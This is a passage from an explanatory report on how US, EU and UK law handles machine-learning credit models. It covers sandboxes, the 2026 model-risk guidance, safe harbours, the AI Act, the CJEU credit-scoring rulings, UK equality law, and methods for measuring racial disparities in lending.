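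Suppose a firm raises £1 million before it enters the sandbox and £1.265 million afterwards, while a similar firm that has yet to enter goes from £1 million to £1.1 million. The 10% rise that both firms share reflects the market as a whole. The remaining increase, which is attributed to the sandbox, is 15% (1.265 ÷ 1.1 = 1.15).

Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the sandbox. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%, for example from 10% to 15%. Entrants were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents. The method accounts for general market trends and lasting differences between firms, but its results would still be misleading if firms tended to enter just when their prospects were improving for other reasons.

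A sandbox may also benefit firms outside it. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found evidence of positive externalities, which are benefits to people or firms outside an arrangement. If firms that had not yet entered the sandbox also gained, comparing entrants with them would understate its effect.

The reason for the funding is less clear. VoxEU's *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding* explains that investors know less than founders about a new product and that uncertain regulation makes this worse. A place in the sandbox might reassure investors about the law, or it might show them that the FCA considered the firm promising. If the second explanation is right, a sandbox that admitted every applicant would lose much of its effect.

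The study also measured funding rather than lending. More capital may help a fintech lender build a better model, but it is not evidence that the model is lawful or that borrowers benefit. A US lender would gain less from a similar sandbox, because it could still face state enforcement and private suits under laws the approval did not cover.

### The 2026 guidance on model risk

General guidance avoids favouring one firm, but it rarely gives a definite answer about a particular model. Ryan notes that the agencies' December 2019 statement on alternative data gave cash-flow data as an example of low risk, because it relates directly to a person's finances, comes from reliable bank records and is easy to explain in a refusal notice. Bankers could infer that data such as social-media activity carried more risk, but the agencies did not say how much.

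Banks had more detailed guidance on how to manage their models. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC set out how a bank should develop, validate and oversee a model, and the FDIC adopted the same guidance in 2017. For instance, a bank was supposed to review every model at least once a year, and its board or the board's delegates had to approve the bank's policies annually. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced this guidance with a shorter, more general version.

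The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. A $5 billion bank that makes most of its loans through a fintech partner could be one of them. Such banks are among the most likely to use machine-learning underwriting, but they cannot tell from the asset threshold whether the guidance applies to them.

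The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The OCC describes both as novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance still covers other AI models, including boosted-tree credit models. This boundary could be awkward for a bank that uses a language model to sort an applicant's bank transactions into categories and feeds the totals into a boosted tree. The guidance would cover only the tree, even though a mistake by the language model could cause the refusal. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that banks should manage excluded tools under their general risk procedures.

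The most striking change is the agencies' statement that failure to comply with the guidance will not result in supervisory criticism. The summary in the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly narrower, stating only that non-compliance "alone" will not result in criticism. A footnote in the guidance preserves the agencies' power to act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

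#### Does it reduce uncertainty?

Sullivan & Cromwell expect the statement to give banks more confidence that they can depart from the guidance if they have a sound reason. A bank no longer has to spend money on an annual review of a minor model just to satisfy an examiner. The guidance also allows for cases where a bank may be unable to see inside a vendor's proprietary model, and describes sound practice as understanding the model and monitoring its results. This should help a bank that buys only a score.

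The opposing case is that the agencies removed a demanding standard without saying what would be good enough. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges its AI, even for systems the new guidance excludes. It also notes that the GAO found the 2011 guidance was a rule for purposes of congressional review, even though it was called guidance, so banks have already seen nominally optional guidance become an obligation.

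Suppose a bank goes two years without validating its credit model. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank would have known that it had missed a review and that an examiner might object. Under the new guidance, an examiner should not object to the missed review alone. But if the model has underestimated defaults and the bank loses money, the examiner may call the bank's oversight unsafe. The bank faces less risk of criticism overall, but it may find out only after the losses that its oversight was inadequate.

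The change therefore makes the rules looser but vaguer. On balance it probably encourages adoption, since a bank can now try a new model without following every step of a detailed procedure. But it does little to resolve the main legal doubt, which is about discrimination. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models, which included an appendix on compliance issues, so national banks now have less written advice on that subject. The agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, which gives cautious banks another reason to wait.

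### ECOA's good-faith defence

ECOA contains a safe harbour for lenders that in good faith follow an official rule or interpretation, or an approval from an authorised CFPB official. The protection remains even if the agency later withdraws the document or a court finds it invalid. Unlike a no-action letter, it protects lenders against claims by private parties as well as by the agency. Upstart could not have relied on its 2017 no-action letter for this defence, because the CFPB had expressly said that the letter was neither an interpretation nor a safe harbour.

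The defence could matter a great deal if a court overturns the CFPB's removal of the effects test from Regulation B. If a court struck down the rule on March 1, 2027, for example, a lender could claim the defence for applicants it refused in February, but not for those it refused in April.

Even the February claim might fail. The lender would argue that it used its model in conformity with a rule under which only intentional discrimination is unlawful. A claimant could reply that the rule did not require the lender to use that model, and that a lender which knew about a much fairer alternative did not act in good faith. Courts have not yet decided how the defence applies to a rule that only narrows liability. A lender that followed a specific instruction, such as the official commentary's list of acceptable comparison groups for refusal notices, would have a stronger defence.

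The defence also covers only liability under ECOA. In the earlier example of a lender operating in three states, it could fully protect the lender against a disparate-impact claim over a personal loan in Texas. For the other five kinds of loan, the claimant could rely on the FHA or state law instead.

An agency can also withdraw an official interpretation. In June 2026 the CFPB withdrew a 2020 advisory on credit programmes for underserved communities because its own change to Regulation B had made the advisory outdated, as reported in Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*. A lender that relied on such a document may keep its protection for past loans but has to reconsider future ones.

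### HUD's proposed defences for algorithms

In August 2019 HUD, the federal housing department, tried to write a safe harbour for models into its rule on disparate impact under the FHA. A lender could have defeated a claim about its model in any of three ways:

1. **Inputs.** It could show that no major input was a close proxy for a protected characteristic and that the model predicted credit risk.
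2. **Industry standard.** It could show that a recognised outside firm had produced the model, and that it was using the model as that firm intended.
3. **Independent review.** It could show that a neutral expert had found the model statistically sound and free of close proxies.

Ryan, writing for the American Bankers Association, thought the defences could be an important first step towards clear guidance. Lenders would have known what evidence to collect, and a small bank could have met the second defence simply by buying a well-known model.

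But a harmful model could also have met them. The first defence applies to each input separately, so it can miss a proxy formed by combining them. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants and two yes-or-no inputs. In each group, 50 people have a "yes" for the first input and 50 have a "yes" for the second, so neither input alone helps predict group membership. But the two answers match for 80 people in the first group and only 20 in the second. A boosted-tree model that refused everyone with matching answers would refuse 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, although neither input alone was a proxy.

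The second defence would have given lenders less reason to check a vendor's model, because they would no longer have been liable for its effects. Applicants would have had to sue the vendor, and courts have not settled when a vendor is responsible for a refusal.

HUD's final rule of September 2020 replaced the three defences with a more general one for policies that predict an outcome accurately, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the rule before it took effect. NCLC's *Comments To HUD on DI Proposal* (2026) objects that HUD's 2026 proposal to repeal its disparate-impact rule would make it easier for lenders to evade the FHA. Repeal would also leave no HUD regulation in which to set out clearer defences.

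### The price of a fixed test

A safe harbour can encourage one lender to adopt a useful model but allow another to stop improving its own. For example, if a regulator protects any model with an adverse impact ratio of at least 0.80, a lender whose model already meets that threshold may not try to raise the ratio further.

The first lender still uses a scorecard. A new model with a ratio of 0.80 would be worth $6 million, but a 15% chance of a $40 million liability cancels out the gain. The safe harbour removes that risk, so the lender adopts the model and approves more people. The second lender already uses such a model and could raise its ratio to 0.90 for $1 million. Without the safe harbour, it would do so, because the change would cut its chance of liability from 15% to 5% and save an expected $4 million. The safe harbour already protects it from that liability, so the change would save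 it nothing.

Whether borrowers gain overall depends on how many lenders are in each position, and there is too little evidence on adoption to tell. A higher threshold would reduce the harm at the second lender but might leave the first one unprotected.

The choice of test matters as much as the threshold. Upstart's first compliance plan in effect set a fixed test, which required the lender either to do no worse than a traditional model or to show that predicted risk was equally accurate for each group. A lender could pass every year while a less discriminatory model was available, because the test did not require it to check whether one existed. The CFPB's 2020 letter partly filled that gap by requiring research into alternatives.

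A regulator could also let protection expire after a set period, or withdraw it when a lender learns of serious harm. Both conditions would make it harder for lenders to rely on an outdated test. But withdrawing protection when lenders learn of harm would again give them a reason not to look for it. And if protection lapsed whenever the model changed, lenders would face the delays that led Upstart to give up its no-action letter.

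## How the European Union and the United Kingdom set expectations for lenders

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists the assessment of individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use of AI and sets out what firms that build or use such systems must do. The UK has no equivalent law. Its regulators apply general duties on discrimination and fair treatment to whatever method a lender uses, and the lender has to work out what those duties mean for its model.

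### Which credit models the AI Act covers

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that a credit score often determines whether someone can get a loan, a home, electricity or a phone contract. A discriminatory score could therefore shut a person out of several essential services. Systems classified as high-risk are allowed but must meet extra requirements.

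Classification depends on what the developer intends the system to do. A lender cannot avoid it by having a loan officer review the results. The draft draws these boundaries:

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Score used to decide on consumer loans or mortgages | Yes |
| Score that a credit agency supplies to lenders | Yes |
| Single system that assesses applicants and sets their interest rates | Yes |
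| Separate system that only sets prices, even if it uses a credit score | No |
| System solely for leisure or travel loans | No |
| Tool mainly for detecting fraud in applications | No |
| System that assesses only companies | No |

The exclusion for pricing leaves a gap. A lender could approve nearly everyone but offer some applicants a 35% interest rate, which many would have to decline. A separate system that set that rate would fall outside the high-risk rules, although ordinary discrimination law would still apply. The exclusion for leisure loans will help few lenders, because the developer must show that the system is intended only for non-essential services, and a general personal loan can pay for a new boiler as well as a holiday.

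The Act might not cover traditional scorecards. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system suggest that some established uses of logistic regression fall outside that definition. If the Act covers a boosted-tree model but not a lender's existing scorecard, the lender has another reason to keep the scorecard.

The high-risk guidelines were still a draft in May 2026, and the European Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even the final version will not be binding. According to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

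### What a lender will have to do

The Act divides duties between a system's provider, which develops it, and its deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds its own model is both. If a fintech firm supplies the model to a bank, the firm is normally the provider and the bank is the deployer. However, the bank becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the system or puts its own name on it.

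The provider must identify and reduce the risks a model poses. For example, a model that uses bank-account data might underrate people with irregular wages. The provider must also check that the training data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It has to document the design and tests, make the system keep logs, and build it so that a person can understand its limits and override it.

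The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put competent staff in charge of oversight, monitor the results and tell applicants that it is using the system. Before first using a credit-scoring system, it must assess the likely effects on people's fundamental rights. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large firm.

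Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a credit model assesses the model and declares that it complies, and no official has to approve it before a lender uses it. The Act sets no minimum adverse impact ratio and does not specify how much accuracy a lender must give up for a fairer model, so a lender could complete all the paperwork and still lose a discrimination case.

The Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment widened the legal basis for such processing. Lenders still need safeguards and may not have the data, but they have much clearer permission to test for bias than US lenders, who worry that such testing could expose them to disparate-treatment claims.

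EU laws other than the AI Act already require banks to validate models and control risks. The European Banking Authority, which coordinates bank regulation across the EU, compared those laws with the AI Act and reported in November 2025 that it had found no significant contradictions. It considered the two sets of rules complementary, though banks might need to do some work to combine them, and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. This should reassure banks that fear conflicting rules, but fintech vendors outside banking regulation have fewer existing procedures to build on.

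### Standards and the postponed deadline

A lender cannot tell from phrases such as "sufficiently representative" how much data is enough. The EU planned to fill in such details with harmonised standards, technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a provider follows a standard whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The presumption works like a limited safe harbour. An authority can rebut it with evidence that the system fails to comply, and it does not protect a lender from a claim under equality law.

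European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines for the Act's standards in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management, while the others were still being developed. That standard will help banks less than it helps vendors, because the Act treats banks that follow EU rules on internal governance as already meeting most of the quality-management duty.

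The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply from August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the 2027 date covers creditworthiness assessment.

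The Commission's guidelines had also missed their February 2026 deadline. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, published by the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes how more than 110 European businesses lobbied for a two-year pause. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time. But a lender that had prepared for August 2026 had spent its money 16 months early, without most of the standards for judging whether it had done enough.

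Credit systems in use before December 2, 2027 will be exempt until their design changes significantly. This gives lenders a reason to launch models before the deadline and then avoid changing them significantly. The exemption helps a bank with a stable model more than a fintech firm that updates often. If a lender launched a model in November 2027 and redesigned it after about eight months, Upstart's former pace, the exemption would end in July 2028.

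Some duties for consumer loans should take effect sooner, because the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive was due to apply from November 20, 2026. It lets applicants ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically, and it bars lenders from using social network data.

### When a score is itself a decision

EU data-protection law already restricts automated lending. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids firms to make fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A firm can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

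A woman identified as OQ was refused a loan and wanted to know how SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it made no decisions because it only sold scores to lenders.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) ruled that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA, which produced the score, would not have had to give the applicant, OQ, an explanation. The bank could not have given one either, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

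The ruling makes a vendor's position clearer than it is under ECOA, where it is still uncertain whether supplying a score makes a firm a creditor. But the Court did not define how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of how banks used the scores. If one bank refuses 98% of applicants with low scores and another refuses 60% after reviewing their files, the ruling clearly covers the scores supplied to the first bank but may not cover those supplied to the second. A vendor that supplies both would need to know how each bank uses the scores, or treat every score as a decision.

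A vendor may also find it harder than a lender to justify an automated decision. The lender can argue that the decision is necessary for the loan contract, but a credit agency usually has no contract with the applicant, so it may need the applicant's consent or a national law that permits scoring. The Court left the German judges to decide whether Germany's law on scoring was adequate.

### What explanation a person is owed

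The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned the explanation of an automated credit assessment. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer, CK, a plan costing €10 a month because the assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges behind those values.

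The Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually used to reach their result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so sending the applicant a complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough. The firm cannot refuse to explain on the grounds that its model is too complicated. The US regulator took a similar position in a circular, but withdrew the circular in 2025.

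The Court also suggested that a firm could explain a decision by telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the earlier example of a two-input model, the lender could tell the refused applicant that it would have approved the loan if their card utilisation had been typical of applicants who were barely approved.

This avoids dividing responsibility for the refusal among hundreds of inputs, as a US notice in effect requires. However, the lender still has to choose which change to mention, since several might have led to approval. A large rise in income might also have been enough, but mentioning it would be less useful to an applicant who cannot earn more. The Court said only that such an explanation could be sufficient in CK's case, so a lender cannot assume that one what-if example will always satisfy the law.

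Trade secrets do not automatically override the right to an explanation. A firm that wants to protect its model must give the disputed information to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when disclosure would reveal a trade secret. A vendor therefore cannot promise a lender that its model will stay completely confidential.

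These rulings do not bind British courts, because the Court decided both after the UK left the EU. The UK kept a version of the GDPR, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restrictions on automated decisions that do not use sensitive data. Firms must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them obtain human review.

### Equality law and the Consumer Duty in Britain

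In England, Scotland and Wales, the Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination. Like disparate impact, this involves a practice that a lender applies to everyone but that puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The practice is lawful if the lender can show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

In the earlier three-state example, an alternative model predicted default almost as well and halved the gap in approval rates between white and Black applicants. Reducing defaults would be a legitimate aim in Britain, but the lender might struggle to show that the larger gap was proportionate. The lender has to justify the practice in Britain, whereas in the US the claimant usually has to prove that a suitable alternative exists.

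British claimants also do not have to explain why a practice disadvantages their group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the UK Supreme Court held that proof of the disadvantage was enough in a case about a civil-service test that older candidates and candidates from ethnic minorities passed at lower rates, for reasons nobody had identified. The same reasoning could help an applicant challenge a boosted-tree model whose interactions nobody fully understands.

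Other features of the law favour lenders. Claimants normally have six months to sue, compared with five years under ECOA, so the legal risk from a past decision ends sooner. If the discrimination was unintentional, the court must consider other remedies before awarding damages. Financial firms may also use age to assess risk if the information is relevant and comes from a source it is reasonable to rely on. But the Act, like the American doctrine, does not specify how much accuracy a lender must give up to reduce a disparity.

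Lenders must also follow the Consumer Duty, which the FCA introduced in July 2023. They have to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial goals. They must monitor whether some groups of customers get worse results than others. The duty does not require a lender to approve everyone, but if a lender used a model that led it to charge older borrowers more than younger ones with the same risk, it would have to investigate and might have to change its prices.

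The Duty can cover harms that discrimination law does not clearly address, such as charging more to people who seldom compare offers. Its breadth also makes it hard to predict what the FCA will accept. Customers cannot sue for a breach of the Duty itself, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a firm to pay compensation.

### The FCA's supervised testing and Parliament's criticism

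The FCA offers some firms more individual help through AI Live Testing, in which they try out systems under real conditions while discussing risks and test methods with the regulator. The first participants, named in December 2025, included the online lender Gain Credit and the banks Monzo, NatWest and Santander. Most of the uses the FCA described, such as financial guidance and complaint handling, were not lending decisions.

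A lender that used live testing for an underwriting model could ask which disparities concerned the FCA and change the model before using it widely. But other lenders would learn little unless the FCA published the lessons. A successful test would not prevent an applicant from suing under the Equality Act, and judges would not have to share the FCA's view. Live testing therefore has the same main weakness as a US no-action letter, although a British lender faces fewer regulators.

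Members of Parliament thought the wider approach was too passive. On January 20, 2026, the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* criticised the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see approach" (Sagar, *Regulators and govt are ‘not doing enough’ to manage AI risks*, 2026). It found that firms have "little practical clarity" (Maddock-Jones, *FCA, Treasury and BoE failing to manage AI risks to financial markets*). The committee also worried about opaque decisions and AI excluding disadvantaged consumers, according to SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms* (2026).

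The committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer-protection rules apply to AI and what senior managers must do to prevent harm. Such guidance could help lenders without a new law. For example, it could explain when a gap in approval rates counts as a poor outcome under the Consumer Duty, and which test results a manager should see before approving a model.

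In January the FCA launched the Mills Review, an inquiry into the long-term effects of AI on retail financial services. HFW's *AI in financial services* reports that when the FCA announced the review, it repeated its intention to rely on its existing principles instead of adding regulations. The three authorities' formal responses to the committee appeared on April 16, 2026. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the finance ministry agreed with the committee that adopting AI safely offered significant opportunities.

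The FCA has a reasonable argument for flexibility. Detailed rules for boosted trees could soon be out of date, whereas a duty to avoid foreseeable harm applies to any technology. But the FCA could keep the duty and still publish guidance with examples of acceptable tests, which would be easier to revise than a statute.

### Which approach gives lenders an answer sooner

A lender that finishes a machine-learning model in January 2027 could use it in Britain under rules already in force and, if the FCA accepts it for testing, get feedback within months. In the EU, the lender could also start using the model, subject to data-protection, credit and equality law, but it might have to wait until late 2027 or later for standards that show how to meet the AI Act's requirements.

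The British approach therefore probably gives an individual lender a useful answer sooner, but the answer may be informal, and firms outside the testing programme may not learn of it. A small lender may have to pay advisers to guess what the FCA would accept, and if the guess is wrong, applicants may be harmed before a supervisor notices.

The EU approach could eventually help more firms, because every provider will be able to read and use the same standards across the EU. In exchange, lenders will have to produce more documentation, even for models that would have caused no harm. For now, they also bear the cost of preparing before the standards are ready. If a lender spends €300,000 on compliance in early 2027 and later has to redo a third of the work, starting early will have cost it an extra €100,000.

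A lender in the EU or the UK still depends on the courts to decide whether a particular disparity is lawful. Their rulings can be authoritative but slow. OQ complained to the German data-protection authority in October 2018, and the Court of Justice ruled on the status of her credit score more than five years later.

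## Measuring differences between groups

US lenders testing their models for disparities often do not know which applicants belong to a protected group, because Regulation B generally bars them from asking about race, religion, national origin or sex. Mortgages are the main exception, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires many lenders to collect and report applicants' race and sex.

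Other lenders may ask, provided they use the answers only to test their own compliance and tell applicants that they need not reply, but few do. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) cites a suggestion that lenders fear the data would support bias claims against them. In 2003 the Federal Reserve rejected a proposal to lift the ban. It thought some lenders might use the data to discriminate, and that lenders would collect it too inconsistently to allow comparisons between them.

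### Estimating race from a name and an address

Lenders therefore estimate race, usually with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two facts from the census: how people with the applicant's surname describe their race, and where the members of each racial group live. For an applicant with surname s in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

$$P(r \mid s,g) = \frac{p(r \mid s)\,q(g \mid r)}{\sum_k p(k \mid s)\,q(g \mid k)}$$

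Here p(r|s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and q(g|r) is the share of the group that lives in that area. The sum in the denominator runs over all the groups and makes the probabilities add up to 100%. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) works through the case of someone named Smith who lives in California:

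| Group | Share of all Smiths | Share of the group living in California | Product | Probability for this Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |

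The products add up to 8.06%, and dividing 1.34% by that total gives the 16.6%. The address lowers the probability that this Smith is Black because only 6% of Black Americans live in California, compared with 12% of all Americans. The CFPB chose a whole state to keep the example simple. In practice it used neighbourhood-sized areas, which can change the probabilities much more.

The formula assumes that, within a racial group, surname is unrelated to where people live. It would give wrong answers if, for example, Black people named Jones were more likely than other Black people to live in a particular neighbourhood.

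The CFPB tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had reported their race. When one Black and one non-Black applicant were chosen at random, the method gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95% of the time. The figure was 90% using only the address and 87% using only the surname. For American Indians and Alaska Natives, the combined method's figure was only 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. The CFPB had dropped 12% of its original sample, nearly always because the surname was not on the census list.

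### How the estimates can hide a gap

Some analysts turn the probabilities into labels, for example by labelling applicants as Black if their probability of being Black is at least 80%. In the CFPB's sample, that rule would have correctly labelled only 4,630 of the 11,871 Black applicants, or 39%, and wrongly labelled 580 other people as Black. The Black applicants it identified probably lived in more segregated neighbourhoods than those it missed, so their approval rate might not be typical of Black applicants overall.

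Another common method divides each applicant among the groups. The Smith in the example would count as 0.166 of a Black applicant and 0.72 of a white one. This keeps everyone in the analysis but tends to make disparities look smaller than they are. Suppose that a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75, and that the race estimates are accurate on average:

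| Applicants | Probability of being Black | Actually Black | Actually white | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 | 36 + 12 = 48 |
| Second 100 | 20% | 20 | 80 | 9 + 48 = 57 |

The weighted approval rate is 49.8% for Black applicants (0.8 × 48% + 0.2 × 57%) and 55.2% for white applicants. The ratio appears to be 0.90 because each group's average includes many people from the other group.

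A regression can avoid this error by estimating how the approval rate changes as the probability changes. Between the two sets of applicants, the probability of being Black rises by 60 percentage points and the approval rate falls by nine. A rise of 100 points would therefore lower the approval rate by 15. Extending the regression line to probabilities of zero and one gives approval rates of 60% and 45%, which are the true figures.

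*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) compared these methods on 54,248 mortgage applications from the Los Angeles area in 2023. The researchers kept the real decisions, races and neighbourhoods but invented surnames, because the public data contain none. The true ratio of Black to white approval rates was 0.87. Weighting with ordinary census data gave a typical error of 10.6 percentage points. Regression gave an error of 2.2 points when the researchers also adjusted the area's racial mix to match applicants' incomes. All the common shortcuts understated the disparity.

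The improvement could be smaller with real data, because Fisher and colleagues generated the surnames in a way that satisfied one of their method's assumptions. They also work for Stratyfy, a vendor. However, McCartan and Fisher, whose team included no Stratyfy staff, tested a related method on North Carolina's voter file, and it reduced the error in estimates of racial differences in party registration by up to 84%.

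Regression also has the weakness of assuming that surname and address affect approval only through race. If a model scores people lower because of the local economy, for instance, the regression will attribute some of that effect to race. In simulations by Fisher and colleagues, regression was more sensitive to this problem than the shortcuts, and it became less accurate than them when living in one area changed the chance of approval by about 30 percentage points.

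#### Current regulatory standing

The CFPB used BISG in its own examinations and enforcement but never required lenders to use it. According to the CFPB's *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans and Fighting Debanking*, the agency focuses on intentional discrimination "with identified victims". It now has little use for BISG, which estimates the probability that a person belongs to a racial or ethnic group but cannot identify victims of discrimination.

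The CFPB declined to confirm that lenders may still estimate race, but nothing in the amended Regulation B appears to forbid it, and other authorities may still expect it. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* points out that bank regulators' fair-lending examination procedures do not depend on the text of Regulation B. Those procedures let examiners consider substitutes for missing data on race and sex. State disparate-impact laws are probably a stronger reason to keep testing. As of early December 2026, a lender could therefore use BISG but had no federal assurance about how to use it or what would follow from the results.

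### The size of a gap and the role of chance

Once a lender knows or has estimated each applicant's group, it can calculate the adverse impact ratio, which is the protected group's approval rate divided by the reference group's. If the lender approves 450 of 1,000 applicants in the protected group (45%) and 600 of 1,000 in the reference group (60%), the ratio is 0.75.

The lender then has to consider whether chance could explain the gap. A standard test divides the difference between the two approval rates by the amount of random variation to expect if the groups really had the same chance of approval:

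$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the overall approval rate, 52.5%. The difference is 0.15 and the denominator is about 0.0223, so z is about 6.7, which practically rules out chance. By convention, analysts call a result statistically significant if z is above 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction only 5% of the time.

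Suppose a small lender approves 24 of 40 reference applicants and 18 of 40 protected applicants. The approval rates and the ratio are the same as before, but z is only about 1.3. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. The small lender's model may be just as harmful as the large lender's, but the sample is too small to show it.

With a large sample, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant. If a lender has 100,000 applicants in each group and approves 60% of one and 59.5% of the other, the difference is statistically significant (z is about 2.3), although the adverse impact ratio is 0.99. A lender therefore needs to look at both the size of the gap and its statistical significance.

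The best-known threshold for the size of a difference is the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of adverse impact. The rule comes from employment practice, not credit law, so a ratio above or below 0.80 does not by itself determine whether a lender has broken the law.

#### Differences in scores and prices

The adverse impact ratio works for yes-or-no decisions. For scores or interest rates, lenders can use the standardised mean difference, which Kumar and colleagues say has precedent in credit. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around the average. If the reference group's average score is 680, the protected group's is 650 and the standard deviation is 60, the result is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5.

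A lender can calculate the standardised mean difference before choosing a cut-off, but the result does not show how many people the cut-off will exclude. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 600 would approve about 91% of the reference group and 80% of the protected group, a ratio of 0.88. A cut-off of 700 would approve 37% and 20%, a ratio of 0.55. The standardised mean difference is 0.5 at both cut-offs.

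### Why equal approval rates can conflict with accurate risk estimates

A lender can also test whether its model is equally accurate for each group. A model is calibrated if its predictions match what happens, so that about 10% of people with a predicted default risk of 10% go on to default. The second stage of Upstart's 2017 compliance plan tested whether its model was calibrated for each group.

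If default rates differ between groups, a calibrated model will often produce different approval rates. Suppose a model gives every applicant a predicted risk of either 5% or 20%, and that both predictions are correct for both groups:

| Group | Applicants at 5% | Applicants at 20% | Expected defaults if all borrowed | Overall default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 800 | 200 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 8% |
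| Protected | 600 | 400 | 30 + 80 = 110 | 11% |

A lender that approves only the lower-risk applicants will approve 80% of the reference group and 60% of the protected group, a ratio of 0.75. It could equalise the rates by also approving 200 protected applicants with a 20% risk. But it would still refuse reference applicants with the same risk, and so would treat equally risky people differently because of their group.

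The lender could instead change the model so that it rated those 200 people as 5% risks. The model would then put 800 protected applicants in the 5% category, and 70 of them, or 8.75%, would default. The approval rates would be equal, but the model would no longer be calibrated for the protected group.

The reason is general. If s is the predicted risk and the model is calibrated for group g, the group's average prediction must equal its default rate:

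$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid g] = P(\text{default} \mid g)$$

Groups with different default rates must therefore have different average predictions, and a lender that applies a single cut-off will usually approve a different share of each group. Approval rates can still be equal, for example if the groups differ only among applicants whose risk is far below the cut-off.

A calibrated model can still be unfair. A lender could assign everyone in a neighbourhood the same average risk and be correct on average, yet refuse many residents who would have repaid. Default rates can also depend partly on earlier lending decisions, since a higher interest rate makes a loan harder to repay.

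### An audit of a fintech platform

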